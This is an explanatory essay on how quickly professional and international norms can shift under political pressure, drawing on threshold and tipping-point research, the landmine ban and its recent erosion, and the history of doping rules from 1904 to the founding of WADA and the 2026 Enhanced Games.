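# How quickly norms on risky technology development can change under political pressure

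## What norms are and how they can change fast

A norm is a shared expectation about what people in a given role should or should not do, which people enforce through approval and disapproval. Norms about how to build, test and use technology mostly change slowly, but occasionally one reverses within months or a few years, and a practice that a whole profession took for granted becomes something its members deny having done. Doping in sport is the best-known example.

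Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The question of how quickly norms can change comes up in this field because the companies building these models treat the work as ordinary competition, while critics called for a slowdown during 2026.

### Norms, stigma and political pressure

Political scientists mostly use the definition of a norm given in Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998): "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity." The word "appropriate" distinguishes a norm from a habit, because people think less of someone who departs from a norm. If all the engineers at a firm use the same text editor but nobody would think less of one who switched, using that editor is a habit.

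Finnemore and Sikkink recognize norm-breaking by the disapproval or stigma that follows. Stigma is disapproval of the people who do something as well as the act, so it can persist after they stop. A norm that everyone has absorbed leaves almost no evidence, because nobody thinks of breaking it or remarks on keeping it. Norms are easiest to study between these extremes, when people feel obliged to give reasons for what they do. In the 1990s, for example, the United States kept explaining why it needed landmines in Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take these explanations as evidence that a norm against mines had begun to form, since a government that recognized no such norm would have had nothing to justify.

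(None of this makes a norm good. Slaveholders thought slavery appropriate, and so did many people who held no slaves. A fast change in norms can be a change for the worse.)

Political pressure means the use or threat of law, prosecution, public money, elections or official censure to change what others do. Customer boycotts and the contempt of colleagues can also move people, but they do not count as political pressure here. Political pressure often follows a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event, such as a death, an accident or an arrest, that puts an already known problem on the political agenda. Specialists may learn nothing new from the event, but it makes it harder for officials to keep doing nothing.

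How fast a norm changed depends on which change is measured: when leading voices condemned the practice, when somebody adopted a binding or formal prohibition, or when people began to behave differently. Practitioners may ignore a law for decades, and a practice can fade before anybody forbids it. Finnemore and Sikkink also separate a norm's strength from behavior because a researcher who measures the norm by the behavior cannot then ask whether the norm affected it.

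### Thresholds

Norms can change slowly as people persuade one another and older practitioners retire. Sudden change is harder to explain, but *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows how a group's behavior can change even when hardly anyone in it changes their mind.

The sociologist Granovetter considered choices between two options where the costs and benefits of each depend on how many other people choose it. His main example is joining a riot, where the police are less likely to catch any one person if the crowd is bigger. Strikes, votes, the spread of birth control and walking out of a boring lecture have the same structure. Each person has a threshold, which is the share of others who must act before the benefits of acting exceed the costs for that person, who then acts too.

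Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have. That number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person at 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person at 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person at 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two others.

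Ninety-nine of the 100 people are the same in both crowds, and the remaining person's threshold differs by a single step. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens. Both descriptions would be wrong about the people, because the difference comes from a gap in the sequence of thresholds.

The general rule is short. Write F(x) for the proportion of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) for the proportion who have acted by time t. In the next period everyone whose threshold is at or below r(t) has joined, so

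r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops at a proportion r for which F(r) = r. In the first crowd F(0) = 1%, F(1%) = 2%, F(2%) = 3%, and the count climbs one step at a time to 100%. In the second crowd F(0) = 1% and F(1%) is still 1%, so it stops there.

A small change in thresholds can also have a large effect when they don't form a neat ladder. Granovetter tried a bell-shaped distribution, again with 100 people, keeping the average threshold at 25 and varying only the spread. As the spread widens, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six. Once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, and with a still wider spread it falls back toward 50. Average opinion is the same on both sides of the jump, so an opinion poll that reported only the average would not show the difference.

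Luck also matters. Suppose thresholds in a large city run evenly from 0 to 99 percent, and crowds of 100 form at random. In about half of those crowds, at most one person riots, because the crowd happens to lack someone with a very low threshold. Friendship can make people more likely to join. A person with a threshold of 50 percent stays out of a crowd where 48 of 100 have joined. But if that person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and gives each friend double weight, the 48 in 100 becomes 63 in 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins. A model that includes friendship seems to describe a profession better than a crowd of strangers does, since a few respected colleagues may count for far more than double.

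When the threshold model is applied to norms, "acting" means refusing or denouncing a practice that others still accept. Political pressure would then work by changing people's thresholds. A credible threat of prosecution makes continuing less attractive, so someone who would have waited for half the profession to stop may now wait for only a tenth. A focusing event with a much smaller effect might still matter if it lowers the threshold of the one person whose inaction was keeping others from acting.

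Granovetter's model has limits. It takes people's preferences as given, and its simplest version assumes that everybody sees everybody else and that nobody who has joined drops out again. Its extreme sensitivity may also be partly an artifact of assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko added a little randomness to individual behavior and found that outcomes became more predictable and depended less on small accidents of composition. With some randomness, somebody will occasionally act without waiting for the usual number of others, which closes the gap in thresholds.

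### Hidden preferences

Forecasters could still use the model if they could see the thresholds, but they usually cannot. The economist Timur Kuran attributes this to preference falsification, in which people misrepresent their private views in public because of social or career pressure.

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) is about revolution. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition seems weak, and each person who hides it makes the opposition seem weaker to everyone else. So a government can look secure while a large part of the population wants it gone. A slight rise in the apparent size of the opposition, even from a minor event, can then be enough to make the government's support collapse. A few more people speak out, which makes it safer for the next few, as in Granovetter's ladder.

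In the magazine Persuasion, Kuran recalls that only weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would never see the great revolution. The Iranian Revolution, the Arab Spring and the Brexit vote also surprised people. Kuran observes that there would be no surprise if everyone's preferences were written on their foreheads.

Even without secret police, pressure from employers, teammates and funders can be enough to keep doubters in a profession quiet. An engineer who privately thinks a product is too dangerous to build, and whose colleagues all seem content, may be surrounded by people hiding the same doubt.

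Kuran adds that such changes look unlikely beforehand and inevitable afterwards, because the event itself exposes the hidden conflicts. This can mislead people who study past cases. Once a practice has been abandoned, witnesses say they always had doubts, and historians find many causes. Some of those doubts were real, but others may be preference falsification in the opposite direction, since people who still see nothing wrong with the old practice now have a reason to keep quiet. Public condemnation can therefore be much stronger than people's private opinions or conduct would suggest.

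The theory of preference falsification is hard to refute because it fits either outcome. Hidden dissent explains why a norm collapsed, and if the norm holds, the dissent may have been too small or may still be hidden. Only independent evidence of what people privately think, such as anonymous surveys or letters written at the time, can distinguish preference falsification from real agreement.

### How large a minority has to be

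Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) directly tested the idea of a tipping point in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs. Both players saw a picture of a face and gave it a name. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they differed. Players saw only their own choice and their partner's, and did not know how large the group was. Every group still settled quickly on one name that all its members used.

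The researchers then brought in confederates, a committed minority who pushed a different name. They ran five trials with two groups each. In each trial, the minority made up less than 25 percent of one group and 25 percent or slightly more of the other.

Every attempt failed when the minority made up 21 percent of its group or less. Some players switched for a while and drifted back, and by the final round only 6 percent of the ordinary players, on average, were using the new name. Every minority of 25 to 31 percent won over the majority, with final uptake between 72 and 100 percent. In one trial, adding a single confederate turned failure into success.

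Centola and colleagues had predicted roughly this from a simple model in which people choose whatever name has served them best in their last dozen or so encounters. While the minority is small, players meet the new name too rarely to gain by switching. Once the minority is large enough, some players meet the name often enough to switch, which exposes others to it more often and leads more of them to switch. People with longer memories are harder to tip, but even when they remember more than 100 encounters, the model requires a minority well below half. Earlier simulations had put the figure as low as 10 percent, which the experiment did not support. Studies of gender conventions in organizations had suggested 30 to 40 percent.

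The number 25 has since had a career of its own, and Centola and colleagues are more careful with it than many who repeat it. They do not expect it to be universal. Their players had money riding on coordination and no feelings about the old name, whereas people in real settings can be attached to what they do. (When they added a bias toward the established convention to their model, the required minority grew only slightly.)

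A larger difference from risky technology is that neither name was better than the other. No player profited from the old name itself, so once enough partners had switched, there was no reason to keep using it. When a practice helps people beat competitors or earn revenue, they still have a reason to continue after the norm changes. That reason may even grow, because the last person still doing it has the advantage to themselves. Nobody in the experiment held power over anyone else, either. Ten groups of strangers naming faces are good evidence that tipping points exist when people mainly want to match each other, but poor evidence about what share of an industry must object before the rest follows.

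### The life cycle of a norm among states

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the spread of norms among governments into three stages, which they call emergence, cascade and internalization. Their account gives leadership and status a larger role than models that wrongly treat governments as interchangeable players in a game.

Norms emerge because particular people, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, push for them. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. The rule that armies treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral is largely a result of those efforts. Norm entrepreneurs need an organization to work from, and they usually have to break existing norms to be heard. The suffragettes, for example, chained themselves to fences and smashed the windows of government buildings.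 At this stage entrepreneurs rely on persuasion, which mostly fails, and many emerging norms never get further.

If the entrepreneurs win over enough states, a norm cascade can begin, in which states adopt the norm faster because others already have. Governments now sign without much domestic pressure because they want legitimacy and a sense of belonging, and because their leaders want others to think well of them. The norm spreads mainly through praise and censure, sometimes backed by sanctions. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop discussing it. Professional training and habit help keep it in place.

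Women's suffrage is the clearest numerical example. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took more than eighty years for twenty countries to adopt women's suffrage. Until 1930, no country adopted it without strong pressure from domestic suffrage organizations. Over the next twenty years, about forty-eight more countries adopted it, including some that faced no such pressure. Twenty countries was about a third of the total in 1930, and Finnemore and Sikkink conclude that tipping rarely happens before a third of countries have adopted a norm.

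Finnemore and Sikkink call the one-third threshold a tentative hypothesis, and the evidence supports no more than that. It rests on few cases, and in each of them scholars located the tipping point after they knew the outcome. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict where and when one will. Their third is also not directly comparable to the quarter found by Centola and colleagues, because states differ greatly in weight and the players in the naming game did not. Finnemore and Sikkink stress that some states are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For example, a ban on a weapon gains little from the support of a country that neither makes nor uses it.

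A norm's content may matter as much as how many supporters it has. Finnemore and Sikkink report the view that norms spread most easily when they protect innocent or vulnerable people from bodily harm that has a short causal chain, or when they concern legal equality. That view would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a powerful temperance campaign, with many of the same organizers, did not. The political scientist Richard Price doubts that content explains so much. Price argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, yet states singled them out for prohibition, and it helped that campaigners could build on an existing ban on poison.

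### The landmine ban

The ban on antipersonnel landmines is the standard example of a fast norm cascade, and since 2025 it has also shown how a cascade can reverse.

Armies had used landmines for decades with little objection. According to the Nobel Prize's *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, several organizations began discussing a joint call for a ban in 1991. In October 1992 six of them, including Human Rights Watch, Handicap International and Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, formally launched the campaign to end the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of landmines. By May 1997 about 60 states, close to a third of the total, supported a ban. France and Britain, both producers, joined them in mid-1997, and South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela was influential well beyond Africa. On 3 and 4 December 1997, five years and two months after the campaign's launch, 122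 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa. (Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states ratified it, but governments signed it in December 1997, and ratification is a separate step.) The treaty came into force in 1999.

The United States, Russia and China all opposed the mine ban. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that a norm can also take off because of great-power opposition, which most theories would treat as an obstacle that the campaign overcame. Petrova studied the mine ban together with the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, and traced in an appendix which governments had declared for a comprehensive ban and when. The early supporters wanted to lead rather than copy their peers, and campaigners praised them for it more than they shamed the laggards. The absence of the great powers plausibly helped, since it left the leading role open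 to countries that seldom get it. If Petrova is right, the cascade started earlier than Finnemore and Sikkink's model allows, and for different motives.

The Mine Ban Treaty also affected the conduct of states that did not join. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, records that the United States, which never signed, used banned mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, made no new ones, and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would adopt almost the whole ban. Bower, in *Entrapping Gulliver*, attributes this to rhetorical entrapment, in which campaigners and domestic politicians kept pointing to the gap between American statements about humanitarian harm and American policy, and successive administrations gradually narrowed it. American conduct changed a good deal without a binding rule, but the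 change was also easy to reverse. On 2 December 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that lets American forces deploy landmines without geographic limits.

By then five members were leaving the treaty. Ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal in March 2025, Finland's prime minister said much the same in April, and all five governments had deposited their notices by 20 August. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect that December, nine months after the first announcement, and the other two followed in early 2026. Ukraine, which could not lawfully withdraw during a war, told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, though the treaty does not provide for suspension.

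All five withdrawing states border Russia or lie close to it, and they cited the security situation in their region. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), a detailed study of Finland's decision by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, lists political shifts in Washington and Helsinki and economic and demographic conditions in Finland, but gives most weight to a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics after the experience of Ukraine. Going without mines had come to seem more dangerous, and nothing in the study's list suggests that Finns objected less to what mines do to civilians.

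States' conduct is changing after the treaty withdrawals. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) cites Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual report, which does much of the treaty's verification (outside checks that states keep the rule). Landmine Monitor has documented that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from its own manufacturers and that Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028. It also found that Ukraine is making and using mines, some of them 3D-printed. Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, which Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) gives as the highest annual total since 2020. But the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) traces the rise chiefly to the civil war in Myanmar and to refugees returning to Syria,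 and the withdrawals cannot explain those casualties because neither country belongs to the treaty.

This history fits the stage model poorly. In that model, nobody debates a norm that has reached the end of its life cycle, and a ban that 166 states had joined seemed to have reached that point. García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, had already identified this weakness, using the prohibition of torture as a test case. States can accept a norm formally and socially, and even hold it as part of their own culture, but still argue about what it requires in a given situation. Compliance is never close to automatic, and the argument continues. García Iommi therefore adds a fourth stage, regression, in which a norm becomes obsolete, changes or is replaced by another.

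A norm can weaken without disappearing. As of November 2026 the treaty still binds 162 states, and Lebanon joined during a conflict. The governments that left felt they owed the others an explanation, which by Finnemore and Sikkink's test means the norm retains some force even over them. At their meeting in December 2025 the treaty's members recorded their "regret" over the withdrawals, and New Zealand, speaking on behalf of Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, objected that the text was too weak. Such censure gives governments a reason to stay, but five had already decided to leave because they feared Russia more.

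## Doping in cycling and Olympic sport

Thomas Hicks won the 1904 Olympic marathon in St. Louis on strychnine, a poison that people then commonly took in small doses as a stimulant. Attendants gave it to him with egg white and brandy during the last miles. Many stories of early doping lack evidence, but Dimeo, in *A Critical Assessment of John Hoberman’s Histories of Drugs in Sport*, accepts this one because Charles Lucas, one of the attendants, described it in print.

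Lucas had no reason to hide the drug use, because the Olympics had no rules about performance-enhancing drugs, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 1904 Olympic Marathon May Have Been the Strangest Ever*. Women's Running recounts that officials condemned runners for cheating by riding in a vehicle, but Lucas could write that "drugs are of much benefit to athletes along the road." He probably would not have boasted like this if he had expected disapproval, although Dimeo leaves open whether some people at the time found strychnine disreputable. The historian John Hoberman, whose work Dimeo reviews, dates the stigma on doped athletes to the 1920s.

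Play the Game, an organization that holds conferences on ethics in sport, says in its history *Doping* that amphetamine and synthetic testosterone arrived in the 1930s and made strychnine obsolete. According to *The truth about Knud* (Dimeo, 2016), amphetamine use was evident in cycling, athletics and football by 1960, but sports bodies had no policy against it, no test for it and no agreement about what they might ban. Some people thought professionals should be free to dope, but many in the International Olympic Committee (IOC) objected that amateur sport ought to be natural.

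### Jensen's death and the bans of the 1960s

On 26 August 1960 the Danish cyclist Knud Enemark Jensen, aged 23, collapsed during the 100-kilometer team time trial at the Rome Olympics, hit his head and died that afternoon. The temperature was around 40 degrees Celsius, and 31 other cyclists suffered heatstroke that day. Jensen lay unconscious for about two hours in a military tent, where it was even hotter.

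People suspected drugs. The Danish team's trainer reportedly admitted handing out Roniacol, a drug that widens the blood vessels and that no rule prohibited, but later retracted the admission, according to Olympedia. Three Italian doctors reported in March 1961 that Jensen had died of heatstroke and that they had found no drugs in his body. Decades later, one of the doctors who performed the autopsy told a Danish journalist that they had found several substances. Nobody has published the full autopsy. Dimeo points out that nothing corroborates the later account and that nobody has explained why the official report would have omitted such a finding. Heat and poor medical care are enough to explain the death, so the amphetamine story is unproven at best.

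The claim that doping killed Jensen spread anyway, mostly through doctors already campaigning against doping. Ludwig Prokop, who worked with the IOC's medical commission, told a press conference in 1972 that the Jensen case had been central to the development of anti-doping. In 2001 Prokop admitted that he had never seen documentary proof that doping caused the death, but maintained that Jensen had not died in vain. The World Anti-Doping Agency's website still stated in 2016 that the autopsy had revealed traces of amphetamine. When Dimeo complained, the agency replied that it had no funds for a further historical review.

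Jensen's death was a focusing event, even if people were wrong about what it showed. The IOC's president, Avery Brundage, had said months earlier that the Olympic movement should address drugs, so the death gave a victim to a campaign that had already begun.

Even with a victim, the campaign took almost eight years after the Rome Olympics to bring about general Olympic testing. Brundage proposed a medical commission in 1962, but the IOC did not properly establish one until 1967. In 1963 the Council of Europe, an organization of European governments, asked the IOC for an international commission on doping and recommended drug tests. The International Cycling Union (UCI) tested cyclists for amphetamine at the 1964 Tokyo Olympics, and France and Belgium passed laws against doping in 1965. The IOC adopted its own policy in May 1967, and in 1968 it had a list of banned substances and began testing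 at the Games.

The British rider Tom Simpson collapsed and died on Mont Ventoux in the 1967 Tour de France, with amphetamines in his body. That death supported the case for a ban far better than Jensen's did, but it came after the IOC had adopted its policy. (Simpson has granite memorials in England and on the mountain, where cyclists still leave tokens of respect. Dimeo contrasts this with Jensen, whom people remember only for doping. Stigma does not reliably land on the people who broke the norm.)

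The 1968 tests covered stimulants, narcotics, antidepressants and tranquilizers, but not anabolic steroids, which build muscle. A year later the West German discus thrower Brigitte Berendonk told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that steroids were common among throwers, weightlifters and decathletes, and that half of runners and jumpers used them. Sports bodies now had a formal rule against doping, but their tests left out much of what athletes took.

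### The Festina affair

For the next thirty years, sports leaders condemned doping and occasionally punished it. The Canadian sprinter Ben Johnson lost an Olympic gold medal in 1988 after testing positive for steroids, and the end of East Germany exposed a state program that had doped children. But according to Play the Game, the public did not grasp the scale of doping until 1998.

On 8 July 1998, three days before the Tour de France, customs officers at the Franco-Belgian border searched the car of Willy Voet, a masseur with the Festina cycling team. They found large quantities of growth hormone, testosterone, amphetamines and erythropoietin (EPO), and arrested him. EPO is a hormone that doctors give to anemic kidney patients. It increases the number of red blood cells, so the blood carries more oxygen. It can also thicken the blood and cause clots (Chlebowska, Michalak and colleagues,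 2026, *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*).

France had laws against doping, and Marie-George Buffet, its minister for youth and sport, wanted to use them. She was a communist who regarded the riders as workers in need of protection from medical abuse. When the race reached France, police arrested Festina's sports director, Bruno Roussel, and its doctor, and found records of a systematic doping program on the doctor's computer. Roussel confessed, and the Tour expelled the team. Police then raided the hotels of other teams. Almost all of this evidence came from searches and confessions, which sports bodies had no power to compel, rather than from drug tests.

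The riders twice sat down on the road to protest against the police. Whittle, who covered the race for *The Times*, recalls in *The 1998 Tour de France* that a member of one team's staff compared the officers to Nazis. The French star Laurent Jalabert quit in fury, predicting that whoever won would be "King of the Dopers." The Spanish teams also withdrew. Only 96 of the 189 starters reached Paris, and dozens of them, including the winner, Marco Pantani, later confessed to doping or turned out to have doped.

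Officials were not much more enthusiastic about the raids than the riders were. The Tour's director first blamed the press for "stupid rumours," and after the race Hein Verbruggen, the UCI's president, wrote to Whittle and called him a demagogue for writing too much about drugs. Any riders who privately welcomed the raids had good reason to hide their real views, which Kuran calls preference falsification, so the protests may have made support for the old practice look stronger than it was.

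The change came from outside the profession, which openly resisted it. The rule was already thirty years old, but governments had stopped trusting sports bodies to enforce it.

### How governments won half of the new agency

The IOC made its own position worse. In late July, during the Tour, IOC president Juan Antonio Samaranch called for a change in the definition of doping, which many people took as surrender. The IOC then announced a world conference in Lausanne, where it planned to set up a new anti-doping agency under its control. Samaranch would be the agency's president, and Alexandre de Merode, who had led the IOC's medical commission since 1967, would run it.

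In *Field-Configuring Events as Temporary Sites for Institutional Change in Sport*, Read, Skinner and colleagues examine how that plan failed, using 624 newspaper articles along with conference documents from the archives of the British Olympic Association. The IOC had prepared carefully. It made the sports federations sign an agreement in November 1998 to support its plan, and IOC board member Thomas Bach warned that federations that refused could lose Olympic television money or even their place in the Games. The IOC held the conference at its own headquarters and gave each government minister five minutes to speak.

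In December, however, it emerged that IOC members had taken bribes to award the 2002 Winter Olympics to Salt Lake City. Governments that had dealt with doping separately began to coordinate. American officials met European and Australian ministers to agree on aims. All fifteen members of the European Union backed common recommendations in January 1999, and a separate group of seven countries, including Canada and Australia, proposed an independent agency.

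The conference opened on 2 February 1999 with 580 people attending. One minister after another used their five minutes to demand that the agency be independent of the IOC. The ministers had different motives. The United States treated doping as part of its general drug problem, Canada had been strict since the Johnson scandal, and the Europeans valued sport as a social tool. But they only had to agree that the IOC should not be in charge. De Merode asked why anyone should trust politicians, who had "financial problems of their own." This was a weak reply because the IOC was in the middle of a bribery scandal. The IOC rewrote the declaration at the last minute, and on 4 February the conference called for an independent agency.

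Read and colleagues attribute the result to timing and to the appearance of consensus, which showed undecided delegates which way opinion was going. That is plausible, but press reports and conference papers mostly record what people said in public. Governments also had powers that the IOC lacked, and French police had used them in raids the previous July. It is hard to tell how much the IOC yielded to arguments and how much to the prospect of more raids and national laws.

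The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) was founded on 10 November 1999, sixteen months after Voet's arrest. Sport and governments fund it equally and hold equal numbers of seats, according to the International Testing Agency (ITA, 2021). Hanstad, Smith and Waddington (2008) conclude in *The Establishment of the World Anti-Doping Agency* that the IOC achieved none of its objectives. But the IOC kept a good deal of influence. WADA's first president was the IOC vice-president Dick Pound, who had said before Lausanne that he did not want governments running sport.

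The UCI and FIFA, the world football federation, also won a concession at the conference. The IOC and the governments had wanted a uniform two-year suspension for a first serious offense, but the two federations refused, arguing that two years could end a professional's career and that courts might overturn the penalty. The final text set the two-year minimum but allowed federations to modify it in "specific, exceptional circumstances." The head of the triathlon federation complained that the rest of the world had "backed down from soccer and cycling." Coercion had worked on federations that needed the Olympics more than the Olympics needed them, but FIFA was not in that position.

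Sponsors seem to have reacted to public scandal rather than to doping itself. According to Play the Game, pressure from big North American sponsors and the public led the IOC to call the conference. Yet the American rider Lance Armstrong, who won seven Tours in a row from 1999, first met opposition from sponsors in 2012, though many journalists had suspected doping for years. By then the United States Anti-Doping Agency had published testimony from 11 former teammates that Armstrong had led a sophisticated doping program.

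### The doping dilemma

The American discus thrower Al Oerter, a four-time Olympic champion, gave one explanation for why athletes resisted a rule that protected their health. He claimed that steroid use was so widespread that young athletes had to join in to stay at the top. An athlete in that position can take drugs while still preferring a sport without them.

In an invented example, two equally good sprinters can each take a drug that does 3 units of harm to the user's health. If only one takes it, that sprinter gains 10 units in prizes and fame, for a net gain of 7, and the other loses 10. If both take it, neither gains an advantage, and each is 3 units worse off than if neither had taken it.

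| | Rival stays clean | Rival dopes |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinter stays clean | 0 | −10 |
| Sprinter dopes | +7 | −3 |

Doping leaves the sprinter better off by 7 in both columns. So both sprinters dope and end up at −3, when they would each have had 0 if neither had doped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a worse result for everyone. In terms of Granovetter's thresholds, no number of clean rivals would make this sprinter stop.

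A ban with testing can change that. Suppose a sprinter who gets caught suffers a penalty worth 100, counting the lost income and the disgrace, and call the chance of getting caught p. Doping is worth 7 before the penalty and costs 100 × p on average, so it stops paying when

100 × p > 7,

that is, when the chance of detection is above 7 percent. If officials also take back the gain of 10, detection costs the sprinter 110 and the figure falls to about 6.4 percent. If the penalty is only 50, it rises to 14 percent. The UCI and FIFA were therefore arguing about something important in Lausanne, because a sport with shorter bans has to catch more people to get the same effect.

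How much disgrace adds to that 100 depends on the norm. In a team where everyone dopes, colleagues may think worse of someone who talks to the police than of someone who uses EPO, and their silence also makes detection less likely. Cyclists called this *omertà*, after the Mafia's law of silence. The example also assumes that the sprinter knows p and decides by calculation, whereas real athletes have to guess p and some would refuse to cheat at any odds. It does show that doping can be almost universal even where people sincerely condemn it, as long as detection is unlikely.

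### Whether athletes stopped

In cycling, the first years after Festina were discouraging. Armstrong won the 1999 Tour, which its organizers had promoted as a fresh start. Whittle lists Festina as the first in a series of scandals, followed by Pantani's expulsion from the 1999 Giro d'Italia, a Spanish blood-doping case and Armstrong's fall. Bjarne Riis, who won the Tour in 1996, did not admit using EPO until 2007. The 2003 scandal around the BALCO laboratory in California showed that doping extended well beyond cycling.

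The number of scandals is a poor measure of doping, because it rises when police and journalists look harder. Drug tests miss athletes who stop doping early enough before the test or use something the laboratory cannot detect. In 2011 WADA therefore invited researchers to ask athletes directly about doping, in a way that made it safe to answer truthfully. The researchers questioned 2,167 competitors at the world athletics championships in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar.

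*Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret et al., 2023) describes the method, called randomized response. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew, without naming the person. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether it was in the first half of the year. If it fell later in the month, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly used a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only a "yes" or "no" and could not know which question it answered.

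They could still estimate the share of athletes who had doped. Suppose 300 athletes take part. About a third of birthdays fall in the first ten days of a month, so about 100 athletes get the harmless question, and about 50 of those say yes. If 137 of the 300 say yes, the remaining 87 must come from the 200 who got the doping question, which is 43.5 percent of that group. In general, if a share y of all athletes say yes, the estimated share who doped is 1.5y − 0.25.

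The survey's unadjusted estimates of doping were 43.6 percent of athletes in Daegu and 57.1 percent in Doha. Chlebowska and colleagues compared them with the drug tests at the same events, of which 0.5 percent and 3.6 percent were positive. The original team lowered its estimates to "at least" 30 and 45 percent to allow for athletes who might have misunderstood or answered at random.

*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) recounts that an embargo held back the results until 2016, although *The New York Times* reported some of them in 2013 and a British parliamentary committee published a confidential draft in 2015. The international athletics federation approved the paper on the results for submission in late 2016, and it appeared online in August 2017 and in print in 2018.

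Petróczi, who had worked on the original survey, now thinks the high estimates deserve less confidence than people give them. The researchers had also tried a second questionnaire, which asked athletes only how many of five statements were true. Four statements concerned birthdays and each had an even chance of being true, and the fifth was an admission of doping. In Daegu the athletes completed both questionnaires, while in Doha each athlete was randomly assigned one. Honest and careful answers to the second would average 2 if nobody had doped, and more if some had. But the average in Daegu was about 1.8, which taken literally would mean that a negative percentage of athletes had doped.

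Some athletes evidently reported too few true statements, and researchers disagree about why. Petróczi and colleagues assumed that part of the sample ignored the instructions and picked one of the lowest options at random, and so estimated doping at 21.2 percent in Daegu and 10.6 percent in Doha, with wide margins of error. They add that most other surveys of this type have produced figures between 0 and 25 percent. Ulrich and colleagues reply that those surveys mostly covered regional or national events, where less is at stake. They also think many athletes lost count because they had to keep the total in their heads. A model that allows for lost counts gives at least 36.7 percent in Daegu and 39.9 percent in Doha, and it fits the whole data set about as well as Petróczi's model.

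The best evidence for deciding between the two methods comes from Doha, where researchers used both to ask about dietary supplements. Athletes have little reason to hide supplement use, and earlier research found that about 70 percent of elite athletes take them. The birthday method gave roughly 70 percent, while Petróczi's analysis of the five statements gave 8.6 percent. An error that large makes the low doping figure for Doha hard to believe. Nobody ran the same check in Daegu, where the true doping rate could reasonably be anywhere from a fifth to nearly a half.

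Even 21.2 percent is about forty times the 0.5 percent of athletes who tested positive in Daegu. If 21.2 percent had doped, a doper's chance of failing a test there was a little over 2 percent, and if 43.6 percent had doped, it was about 1 percent. Tests at other times of the year would raise the chance of being caught, so the comparison with the 7 percent in the invented example is rough, but both figures are well below it.

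The survey cannot show whether doping fell after 1999, because nobody ran a comparable one in 1997. Other evidence is only suggestive. *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement* (Hu, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 18 percent of athletes at the 2011 world championships had manipulated their blood, compared with 15 percent at the 2013 championships. The researchers who made the estimate credited the fall to the biological passport, a record of each athlete's blood values over time that WADA introduced in 2009. A passport can reveal an unnatural change even when no test finds the drug, a kind of verification that the 1960s rules lacked. However, a fall of three percentage points over two years is weak evidence of a broader decline.

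What athletes say about drugs seems to have changed more. Hu and colleagues describe an old poll in which over half of 198 aspiring Olympians said they would take a drug that guaranteed success but killed them within five years. Much later, about 1 percent of 211 athletes said they would accept the same bargain. The later group ranged from regional to international level, so the two groups are not really comparable, and athletes may also have become better at giving the expected answer. About 12 percent of the later group said they would dope if it carried no health risk.

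Elite sport still has a doping problem. Fleming (2026) reported in *Pro Marathoners Grapple With the Sport’s Pervasive Doping Problem* that recent high-profile drug cases were a concern ahead of the New York City Marathon in autumn 2026.

### The Enhanced Games

On 24 May 2026, 42 athletes competed in Las Vegas at the first Enhanced Games, a contest in swimming, sprinting and weightlifting that openly permitted doping. Its Australian founder, Aron D'Souza, bases his argument on the gap between the rules and what athletes do. Oetiker (2026) reports in *Enhanced Games end with only one new world record* that D'Souza calls the fight against doping hypocritical and claims that 99 percent of athletes would dope anyway. No survey supports a figure anywhere near that, but his argument would have little appeal if the true figure were close to the 0.5 percent of tests that come back positive.

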